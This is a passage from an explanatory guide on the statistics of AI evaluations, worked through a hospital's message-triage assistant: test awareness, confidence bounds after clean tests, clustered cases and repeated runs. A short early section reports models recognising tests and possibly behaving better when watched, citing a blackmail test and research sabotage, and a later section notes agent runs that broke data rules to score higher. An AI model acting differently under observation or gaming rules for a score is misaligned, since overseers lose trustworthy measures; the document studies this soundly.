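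Researchers at OpenAI proposed removing the last reply from a real conversation and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote the original conversation still influenced the result, even when they replaced the last nine messages. Serious failures are also rare in real conversations. Testers can't safely let a model try something destructive with real tools, so they have to simulate those situations, and a simulation may be easier to recognise.

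*Compare behaviour in tests and in use.* The hospital could send the assistant the same messages through both the test account and the ordinary patient portal. It should also send some messages twice through the same route, because the assistant may vary from run to run for other reasons. Nayan and colleagues ran this kind of control with identical harmless prompts and found an average difference of only 0.14 percentage points. Comparing the two routes detects only the effects of the signs of a test that the testers think to vary. If the assistant recognises the messages as invented, it may treat them as a test by either route.

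A silent trial avoids this problem because it has no artificial messages for the assistant to recognise. The assistant reads live messages while staff sort the inbox as usual, and clinicians later label the messages without seeing its flags. In 30 days, the hospital would collect about 1,200 urgent messages, four times as many as the developers used. Clinicians would have to read the unflagged messages too, since these include any urgent ones the assistant missed. If the trial's miss rate differs from the developers' result, the cause might be a different mix of messages, so the hospital should compare the results group by group.

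Some test tasks have no counterpart in ordinary use. For example, a developer can't observe how often a model sabotages research outside tests if nobody has yet given it the chance. *The Evaluation Differential* calls a claim undetermined when nobody can estimate how much a model's behaviour differs between tests and ordinary use.

Evaluators can measure test awareness and report it with the score, as *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) shows. It compared models' written reasoning when a preference appeared in the user's message and when it appeared in a tool's output. An AI grader flagged signs of evaluation awareness in 2.7% of the first group and 0.9% of the second. Removing those transcripts reduced the gap between the groups by at most 0.002 for any model, so flagged awareness doesn't explain the result. Awareness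 that the models never stated could still have had an effect.

Kaplan used a different check in a study of how models' behaviour changes after further training. He had AI models rate how much each question looked like a test, and found that behaviour changed as much on the most test-like questions as on the others. He still doesn't rule out an effect from evaluation awareness, which he calls the blind spot of any method that relies on behaviour alone.

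*Examining internal activity* can reveal that a model recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. Testers can then weaken the internal signal of that recognition and see whether behaviour changes. This requires access to the model's internals, which the hospital and most other buyers don't have. In Anthropic's blackmail test, weakening the signal substantially reduced unstated awareness, but the remaining level was still fairly high. Near-zero misbehaviour in that test therefore doesn't prove that the model would behave as well if it didn't suspect a test at all. Stronger interventions can damage the model's output, and one of the models that Heidari and colleagues studied returned empty responses under some settings.

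Some claims still hold if a tester can't measure how the assistant's behaviour differs between test and use. A miss in a test proves that the assistant can miss an urgent message, even if the test was easy to recognise. A low miss rate can support a claim about use if there is independent evidence that misses are more likely under the test conditions than in use. The developers have no such evidence, so for now their result of zero misses shows only how the assistant handled messages in their test.

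## Work out what the number of tests can support

Even if the hospital had good reason to believe that the assistant treats test messages and patients' messages alike, the developers' perfect record could still be luck. An assistant that misses one in 300 urgent messages has about a 37% chance of missing none in a test of 300 independent urgent messages. The hospital therefore needs to know which miss rates the record rules out.

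### The bound after a clean test

Let *p* be the true miss rate and *n* the number of test messages. If the messages are independent and each has the same chance *p* of being missed, the chance that the assistant catches all of them is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

At 95% confidence, testers rule out any miss rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the confidence bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Solving for *n* gives the number of clean tests that testers need to rule out a rate of *p*:

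*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

When *p* is small, this is close to 3/*p*, so ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests. The table also shows how many tests are needed if the system fails once or twice, and how long the hospital takes to receive enough urgent messages for a clean test.

| Rate to rule out | Tests, no failures | Tests, one failure | Tests, two failures | Time to receive the messages for a clean test |
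|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | Less than a day |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 7.5 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 75 days |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 47,400 | About 63,000 | About 2 years |

With 300 clean results, the developers can show with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below 0.99%, which allows for up to about 145 missed urgent messages a year. To support their claim of fewer than 1 miss in 1,000 at the same confidence, they would need 2,995 clean results, about ten times as many. Their 300 results support that claim with only about 26% confidence (1 − 0.999^300).

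A 95% confidence level means that testers who always calculate the bound this way will set it below the true rate at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this assistant has a 95% chance of missing fewer than 0.99% of urgent messages. To work out that probability, the hospital would also need to say how likely each possible miss rate was before the test.

### What one failure changes

If the assistant misses one message, testers have to add the chance of exactly one miss to the chance of none:

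(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) ≤ 0.05.

This raises the number of tests by nearly 60%. One miss in the developers' 300 messages would have raised the bound from 0.99% to 1.57%, which is about 229 missed messages a year.

Testers should decide how many failures to allow before they start. Suppose they plan 299 tests to rule out a failure rate of 1%, see one failure, and extend the test to 473. This gives the assistant two chances to pass. If its true failure rate is 1%, it has about a 5.0% chance of passing the original test and a further 2.6% chance of passing after the extension. The real confidence level is therefore about 92%, although each calculation on its own seems to give 95%.

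A test that allows no failures will also reject many good systems. An assistant that misses 1 message in 2,000 is twice as good as the developers claim, but it has only a 22% chance of handling 2,995 messages without a miss. Allowing two misses in 6,294 messages raises its chance of passing to 39%, with the same protection against a bad assistant. An assistant that misses 1 in 10,000 would pass the 2,995-message test about 74% of the time.

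### Test cases that resemble one another

These calculations all treat the test messages as independent, but the developers wrote five wordings of each of 60 templates. If the assistant always catches either all five wordings of a template or none of them, the developers have only 60 independent tests. The bound is then 4.9%, or about 711 missed messages a year.

The truth is probably somewhere between 60 and 300. Survey statisticians handle such cases with the *design effect*,

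1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, which measures how closely results within a group resemble each other. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent cases that would be equally informative. For the developers' test, *m* is 5:

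| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent messages | 95% bound | Missed messages a year at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 300 | 0.99% | 145 |
| 0.2 | 1.80 | 167 | 1.8% | 260 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 100 | 3.0% | 431 |
| 0.74 | 3.96 | 76 | 3.9% | 566 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 60 | 4.9% | 711 |

The value of 0.74 is an estimate of ρ from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) for a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of each school maths problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much the score varied. The standard deviation was 2.65 percentage points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.24 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. The formula for ordinary 95% intervals does not account for the templates, so the intervals stayed about as wide, and the share that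 contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

Other groupings matter much less. Qiu estimated a ρ of only 0.037 between tasks from the same software project in SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects provided only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark.

The hospital can't work out ρ from the developers' results, because a test without misses has no variation to measure. Qiu proposes estimating ρ from a pilot or from earlier systems' results. On SWE-bench Verified, the results of ten earlier systems predicted the extra variation for a typical new system to within 3% if the tasks came from at least two projects. The prediction used a fuller formula, which accounts for the limited number of projects and tasks. On the maths benchmark, the simple design effect underestimated the extra variation by 13–21%.

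For the hospital, 0.74 is only a rough guide. Qiu averaged 16 attempts at each maths problem, which removes some of the random variation, so single attempts would probably have a lower ρ. The design effect also describes variation in an average score, so applying it to a bound after a clean test is an approximation. A cautious reader would use 60 until the developers show that the wordings succeed and fail independently.

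Adding a wording to an existing template provides less evidence than adding a new template. If ρ is 0.74, the developers would need 2,995 templates with one wording each to support their claim, or about 2,370 templates with five wordings each, which is 11,860 messages in all. Real messages can also form groups, since one patient may write several times about the same problem.

### Standard errors and comparisons

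Most published tests report an accuracy well below 100%, and evaluators usually express its uncertainty as a *standard error*, the typical amount by which the score would vary with a different sample of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to apply this and other standard statistical methods to language models. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imagined population. For a score *s* on *n* independent questions that are either right or wrong,

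SE = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*),

and the 95% interval is *s* ± 1.96 × SE. For a score of 80% on 400 questions, the interval runs from about 76% to 84%.

When questions come in groups, Miller recommends a clustered standard error:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s*)(*s*ⱼ − *s*),

where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. If a model tends to get all the questions in a group right or all of them wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

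Miller calculated both ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large, so the questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each maths question into several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Messing which found that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40–60% too small, so the correct figures would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

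Someone choosing between two systems should test both on the same cases and analyse the differences case by case. Suppose the hospital tries two assistants, A and B, on the same 1,000 urgent messages. A misses 30 and B misses 20. Treating the results as separate samples gives a difference of 1.0 percentage point with a standard error of 0.70. The 95% interval then runs from −0.4 to 2.4, so B's advantage could be luck.

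But suppose both assistants missed the same 18 messages, A alone missed 12, and B alone missed two. The 18 shared misses don't help us tell which assistant is better. The standard error of the paired difference is only 0.37 points, and the interval runs from 0.3 to 1.7 points. By an exact calculation, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time if the assistants were equally good, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

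Miller also gives a formula for planning such a comparison. In its simplest form, the number of independent questions is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ω² / δ²,

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and ω² is the variance of the difference between the two systems' scores on a question. The constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In Miller's example, with ω² at 1/9, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions. The full formula has further terms for how much a system's answers vary when it tries the same question again.

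### Why the usual interval fails in small tests

The interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. With few results, the approximation can be poor. The developers' zero misses in 300 messages would give a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, but 300 messages can't prove that the assistant never misses. One miss would give an interval from −0.3% to 1.0%, although a miss rate can't be negative.

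Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem with simulated tests whose true accuracy they knew. Intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time with 100 independent questions, and less often with fewer. In small tests with grouped questions, clustered standard errors also failed, and only a Bayesian model that represented the groups gave intervals with the right coverage.

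Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their title suggests. They accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and Miller recommends it for tests with many questions. Many specialised tests are much smaller. Bowyer and colleagues argue that testers might as well use better methods for tests of every size, since these methods are easy to apply and do no worse on large tests.

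For independent questions, they recommend either the Wilson interval, which is a more accurate approximation, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. They consider the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval unnecessarily wide. The bound based on (1 − *p*)^*n* is a one-sided version of that exact interval.

The hospital still has a reason to keep the exact bound. For 300 clean tests, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is about 0.89%, compared with 0.99% for the exact bound. But an assistant with a miss rate of 0.89% would have a clean record 6.8% of the time, more than the 5% that a 95% bound should allow, so the Wilson bound is a little too optimistic. Bowyer and colleagues averaged their results over accuracies spread evenly from 0% to 100%, whereas the hospital cares about one end of that range. A bound that is too low is also worse for patients than one that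 is slightly too high.

### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

An interval also depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all the potential questions similar to those in the benchmark.

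The same score usually estimates both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the uncertainty differs. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the system may answer the same question differently next time. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because the evaluator could have drawn other questions. The developers' result leaves little doubt about how the assistant did on their 300 messages. The hospital needs to know how it will do on messages nobody has written yet, so it needs the wider interval.

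Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. One model can therefore be reliably better on the benchmark's questions without strong evidence that it would be better on similar ones.

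The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √*n*, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. If evaluators who use it don't say which accuracy they are estimating, readers can't interpret the interval.

Keller and colleagues also tried *generalized linear mixed models*, which other sciences have long used. In a simple version, the log odds of a correct answer equal a term for the system's ability plus a term for the question's difficulty. The model treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution and estimates how widely they vary. This method gave scores similar to the simple average, with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the questions, and evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data.

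The same average score can hide different sources of variation. According to NIST, a set of language models scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Performance varied more from question to question on the task about small tables, while the models more often gave inconsistent answers to the same question on the task about whether logical arguments were valid. Adding questions would be especially useful for the first task, and repeating each question would be especially useful for the second.

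On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulty of questions for the models was only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. The hospital should therefore be careful about letting clinicians decide which messages are "easy" and need fewer tests. A mixed model would add little to the analysis of the developers' test, since a perfect record contains no information about which messages are harder.

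### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

For some systems, even one failure in a million uses would be too many. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such a system. Their example system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, so its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

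The calculation assumes a constant chance of failure and treats the software as a black box, meaning testers see only its inputs and outputs. If the chance of failure changed during a mission, testers would need to estimate it at each point in time, which would take even more testing.

Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one program whose failure rate had fallen steadily as engineers removed bugs. On that trend, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

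*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in records from a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times the new estimate. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so the remaining ones are rarer and removing each one improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would give confidence that it hadn't.

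Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone should expect after a clean test. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. For a person with no prior knowledge, they showed that the chance of surviving a further time *t* after a time *t*₀ without failure is

*t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀).

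When *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half. By the same reasoning, someone who knew nothing about the assistant except that it passed all 300 of its tests should give about even odds that it will catch the next 300 urgent messages. The chance of a whole year without a miss would be about 2%.

These results assume that the tests match actual use, that the failure rate is constant and that the observer has no prior knowledge of the system. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence could justify starting with more confidence. A good record with similar products gives only limited support. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer who began with no view about it should put the chance of another success at (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. Mathematical proofs may contain mistakes, and the formal description they rely on may not match the real system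 and its surroundings. Combining several kinds of evidence does raise confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini thought that the result would still fall far short of the most extreme requirements.

Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit of about 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They deny this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at the debate. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing someone can afford.

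Some systems are much easier to test than an aircraft's controls. Butler and Finelli noted that a short test can cover years of use if a system receives inputs rarely but processes them quickly. The hospital's assistant is one such system and, at one message a second, could read 30,000 urgent messages in under nine hours. It is harder to find realistic messages and decide which are urgent. The hospital would need two years to receive that many, and a clinician who spent a minute on each would need 500 hours to label them. Littlewood and Strigini add that when testing becomes easy, doubts about the harness and the grader matter more than the number of tests.

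### Adding other evidence to the tests

Littlewood and Strigini's argument allows for good evidence from outside the test, but that evidence is hard to turn into a prior. A hospital might have grounds to say that the assistant is probably very reliable, but little basis for assigning a probability to every possible miss rate. An invented prior could make the result look far better than the evidence justifies.

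*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires the assessor to specify only the parts of the prior they can defend. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain the basic method in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method finds the one that leads to the least confidence in the claim after the test.

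For a clean test of *n* independent cases and a claim that the failure rate is at most *b*, the worst case is easy to work out. The probability θ sits at ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal. The rest sits just above *b*, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as possible. The resulting confidence in the claim is

θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)^*n*].

Suppose the assistant has worked well at other hospitals, and this hospital uses that experience to judge how likely it is to miss no more than 1 urgent message in 10,000. The claim is still at most 1 in 1,000:

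| Confidence in the 1-in-10,000 goal before the test | Minimum confidence in the claim after 300 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 4,810 |
| 50% | 57% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 84% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 92% | 830 |

The developers' 300 tests should change a hospital's confidence in the claim only a little, however confident it was beforehand. Strong prior evidence can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, but a hospital that starts out 50% sure of the claim needs slightly more than the 2,995 in the standard calculation. Unlike the standard calculation, the Bayesian one gives the probability that the claim is true, and reaching 95% takes more tests if the claim was doubtful to begin with.

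The method therefore doesn't remove the limit that Butler and Finelli described. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence in a goal of one failure in ten billion would need about 3.3 billion clean tests to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion. Most of the confidence in such a claim has to come from the prior evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, list possible sources, including extensive successful operation in other environments, detailed analysis of the code and the quality of the development process. The hospital can't also use the 300 test results as prior evidence, because it would be counting them twice.

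A failure also lowers confidence more here than in the standard calculation. If the prior allows a failure rate of exactly zero, the worst case assigns all the confidence in the goal to that rate. A single failure rules that rate out, so the confidence falls to zero. To avoid this, the assessor has to state the lowest believable failure rate. With a minimum of 1 in 100,000 and a starting confidence of 50%, one failure raises the requirement from 3,270 tests to about 7,600.

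Salako and Muhammad solve the related problem of finding the lowest chance that a system will handle its next *m* inputs without failure. For the hospital with 50% prior confidence, 300 clean tests support about an 80% chance of catching the next 300 urgent messages, compared with even odds for someone with no other evidence. The worst case here places the other half of the probability at a miss rate of about 0.3%, rather than just above 0.1% as it did for the claim. Salako and Muhammad point out that a prior is conservative only for a particular question, so an assessor can't use one cautious prior for everything.

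These calculations still treat the test results as independent, but failures may come in runs. If the software that passes messages to the assistant breaks down, it may miss every message until someone repairs it. Salako and Zhao model this by letting the chance of failure depend on whether the system failed the time before. Under some conditions, a clean record supports less confidence than a record with a few failures. A likely reason is that a long clean run could come from either a reliable system or an unreliable one in a good spell, while scattered failures are evidence against long spells.

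They also found that if the assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, favourable results can eventually lower that confidence further. Assuming independence is sometimes harmless, but Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from it can have a large effect. If the developers ran all 300 messages in one night, the hospital has no evidence about how often such breakdowns occur. Spreading the same number of messages over several weeks would make the test more likely to include one.

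## Repeat the test and measure how much the result moves

The developers ran each of their 300 messages through the assistant once. A second run might have given different results, because an AI system can flag a message on one run and miss it on the next, even if nobody has changed the system.

*Repeatability* is the agreement between results when the same team reruns a test on the same configuration. *Reproducibility* is the agreement between results when a different team runs the test from its description. A result can be repeatable without being reproducible. For example, if the developers' grader relies on an instruction missing from their report, the developers could find no misses on every run while another team finds twenty.

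### What a single pass can hide

Suppose the assistant always flags 290 of the 300 messages but misses each of the other ten one time in ten. Its true miss rate on the test is

(10 × 0.1) / 300 ≈ 0.33%,

which is more than three times the rate the developers claim. If the hospital's inbox resembled the test, the assistant would miss about 49 urgent messages a year.

A single pass through the test would still have a 35% chance of showing no misses (0.9^10). Three passes would have a 4% chance, and ten passes about 1 chance in 38,000. The developers already have the messages and labels, so two more passes would take little effort and would probably expose a fault of this kind.

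### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it picks one. Runs of the same test can differ for at least four reasons:

- *Sampling.* The software usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks the less likely ones.
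- *Arithmetic.* The probabilities themselves can change slightly with the load on the server.
- *The environment.* A tool may respond late, a website may change or a request may time out.
- *The grader.* An AI grader is also a language model, so its verdicts can vary for the same reasons. The 23 runs of LiveMCPBench described earlier mixed this variation with the agent's own.

At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. This removes the randomness of sampling but leaves the other three sources. The arithmetic varies because computers round the result of each addition, which makes the order of the additions matter. On a computer that kept only four digits, (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 would come to 1,000, but 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) would come to 1,001. Providers process customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are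 almost equally likely, the resulting difference in rounding can change which one the software picks.

Each token influences all the later ones, so a tiny difference can grow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) compared two runs of one model on the same programming task at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens were identical. In one run, the model then planned to "search" for a piece of code, looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the other, it planned to "check" the source code, searched the whole directory and solved the task.

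Temperature 0 can also change the ability that testers want to measure. One model in the study, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. The hospital should therefore test the assistant several times at the temperature it will use in practice.

### How far scores move

Bjarnason and colleagues combined three models, two harnesses and two temperatures into 12 setups and ran each setup ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a setup's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation for any of the models.

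A developer who reports a gain of two or three points from one run of each version may therefore be reporting noise. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of each version, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. That many runs are enough to show which version does better on the same 500 tasks, but not which would do better on new ones.

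An average score can also vary less between runs than the results on individual cases. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran one coding agent five times on each of 32 cases. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 across runs on a 100-point scale. But the agent passed the objective checks every time on just 15 cases, failed them every time on one, and had mixed results on the other 16.

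Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the same agent's score on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679, even though the testers reset the software to the same starting state before each run. On another task, two models had the same best score, 0.80, but one could not reach it consistently, so a single run of each might have made them look equally good.

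### Succeeding every time

Two measures describe this kind of variation. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. If the chance of success on one attempt is *p* and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k = *p*^*k*.

For a whole benchmark, testers average each measure over the tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues give these results for two of their setups:

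| Model | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If DeepSWE-preview had had the same 34.4% chance of solving each task, it would have solved 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and only 0.5% all five times. The actual figures are much closer together because the model could nearly always solve some tasks and almost never solve others.

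The right measure depends on the claim. Pass@k suits an assessment of whether a model could help an attacker who can keep trying, while pass^k suits a system that has to do the same job correctly every day. The hospital's claim is about single attempts, since the assistant reads each message once, but repeated results would still show which messages it handles unreliably.

Repeated runs matter because systems with the same average can fail in different ways. One assistant might always miss the same three of the 300 messages, while another might miss each message one time in a hundred. Both have a miss rate of 1%. The hospital could send messages like those three straight to a nurse, but it couldn't single out messages this way for the second assistant. Princeton University's comment on NIST's draft guidance makes this argument for requiring repeated runs. The draft treats them mainly as a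 trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also tells evaluators to weigh the number of trials against their budget. It considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations are acceptable.

The Princeton comment draws on Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, they divide reliability into four parts:

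- *consistency*, or behaving the same way when conditions are the same
- *robustness*, or coping with faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions
- *predictability*, or having confidence that matches the chance of success
- *safety*, or limiting how often an agent breaks its constraints and how much harm results.

They defined 12 measures across the four parts and applied them to 15 models, running each task five times. They set the temperature to 0 where the model allowed it. The tasks came from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. From τ-bench they used only the 26 airline tasks that earlier researchers had verified.

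To measure consistency of outcome, they average (2*p̂* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p̂* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. An agent that fails every time gets a perfect score, so the measure means little without the success rate beside it. Using so few runs also inflates the score slightly. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.2 over five runs, but its score would approach 0 over many.

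Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most models handled faulty tools well, but rewording an instruction disrupted them more. Recent models were better at matching their stated confidence to their average success rate, but not reliably better at identifying which tasks they had failed.

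Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. They ran only two benchmarks, with one harness each, so the results might differ with another harness.

### More cases or more repeats

Testers with a limited budget have to choose between running more cases and running the same cases more often. For *n* independent cases run *k* times each, the variance of the average score is

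B/*n* + W/(*nk*).

B is the variance between cases, which measures how much the chance of success differs from one case to another. W is the average variance within a case, or the average of *p*(1 − *p*). Adding cases reduces both terms, but adding repeats reduces only the second. Even unlimited repeats can't reduce the variance by more than a factor of

1 + W/B.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this ceiling in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* by running 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the prompt. After excluding two models that had run under different settings, they found a median ceiling of 1.34 and a range of 1.05 to 1.71. Unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Repeats helped so little because, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about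 80% of the problems.

Other tests leave more room for improvement. The figures from Bjarnason and colleagues give an approximate ceiling for SWE-bench Verified. For DeepSWE-preview, 37.4% of tasks had mixed results over five attempts (pass@5 minus pass^5). A task with success chance *p* gives mixed results with probability 5*p*(1 − *p*)[1 − *p*(1 − *p*)], which is between 3.75 and 5 times *p*(1 − *p*), so W is between 0.075 and 0.100. The total variance, B + W, is 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.226, so the ceiling is between 1.5 and 1.8.

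The table compares this with similar calculations for other tests and for the ten unreliable messages in the hospital's example:

| Test | Ceiling (1 + W/B) | Most that repeats can narrow the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems, median model (Zhou and colleagues) | 1.34 | 14% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Devstral-2 | 1.3 to 1.5 | 12% to 17% |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview | 1.5 to 1.8 | 18% to 25% |
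| The 32 cases run by Podivilov and colleagues | About 2.7 | About 39% |
| The hospital's ten unreliable messages | 10.3 | 69% |

The fourth figure is especially rough because the 32 cases come from only 16 scenarios. Still, repeats seem to help more when an agent has to take many steps, perhaps because it has more opportunities to go wrong. They help most when failures are rare and intermittent. In the hospital's example, W is 0.0030 and B is only 0.00032, so nearly all the variance is within messages. Ten passes would cut the standard error of the miss rate from 0.33 to 0.14 percentage points. Testing 3,000 different messages once each would cut it to 0.11, but clinicians would have to label 2,700 new messages.

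If each new case costs *c* times as much as one run, the best number of repeats is

*k* = √(*c* × W/B).

On the programming problems, W/B was about 0.28, so a second run was worthwhile only if a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. In the hospital's example, W/B is 9.3. If a labelled message cost 20 times as much as a run, the best number of runs per message would be about 14.

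Testers have to estimate W and B before using this formula, and Zhou and colleagues recommend doing so with a pilot of two or three runs. Their results come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, and they expect the ceiling to change with both. Testers can't estimate the ratio from a pilot with no failures, so the developers would still have to guess it if their next two passes also had none.

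Repeating the same messages does not replace testing new ones. If the developers ran their 300 messages ten times without a miss, they would have 3,000 clean results, just over the 2,995 they need to support their claim. But those results would support the claim only for those 300 messages, not for patients' messages. Suppose the assistant always misses a certain kind of message, which makes up 0.9% of urgent messages. There would be a 7% chance that none of the 300 was of that kind, and running them again would not change that chance. After ten clean passes, the bound for new messages is still 0.99%.

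Zhou and colleagues found that treating repeats as extra cases made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems. It also made them about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set, because it counted lasting differences in difficulty as random variation. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard were too close to separate.

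### One task repeated 52 times

A company that wants an agent for one job may care more about how much results vary on that job than about an average over hundreds of tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late, and asked them to improve it. They used AUROC, the measure described earlier, to score how well each program ranked late flights above punctual ones among a million flights the agents never saw. They paired three agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times under fixed settings.

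Repeated runs of the same agent and model varied more than the averages for different agent-model pairings. Among runs that followed the task's data rules, the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, while the best and worst pairings' averages were 0.0095 apart. Someone who compared two agents on the same model, with three runs of each, would have ranked the weaker one higher 28–44% of the time. Reliably detecting the observed differences between agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

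A few runs were enough to find a good program, though. Keeping the best of three attempts, after excluding programs that broke the data rules, raised the median score by 0.0081. Ten of the 312 runs broke those rules, including the seven highest-scoring runs in the study, so anyone choosing by score alone would likely have picked one of them.

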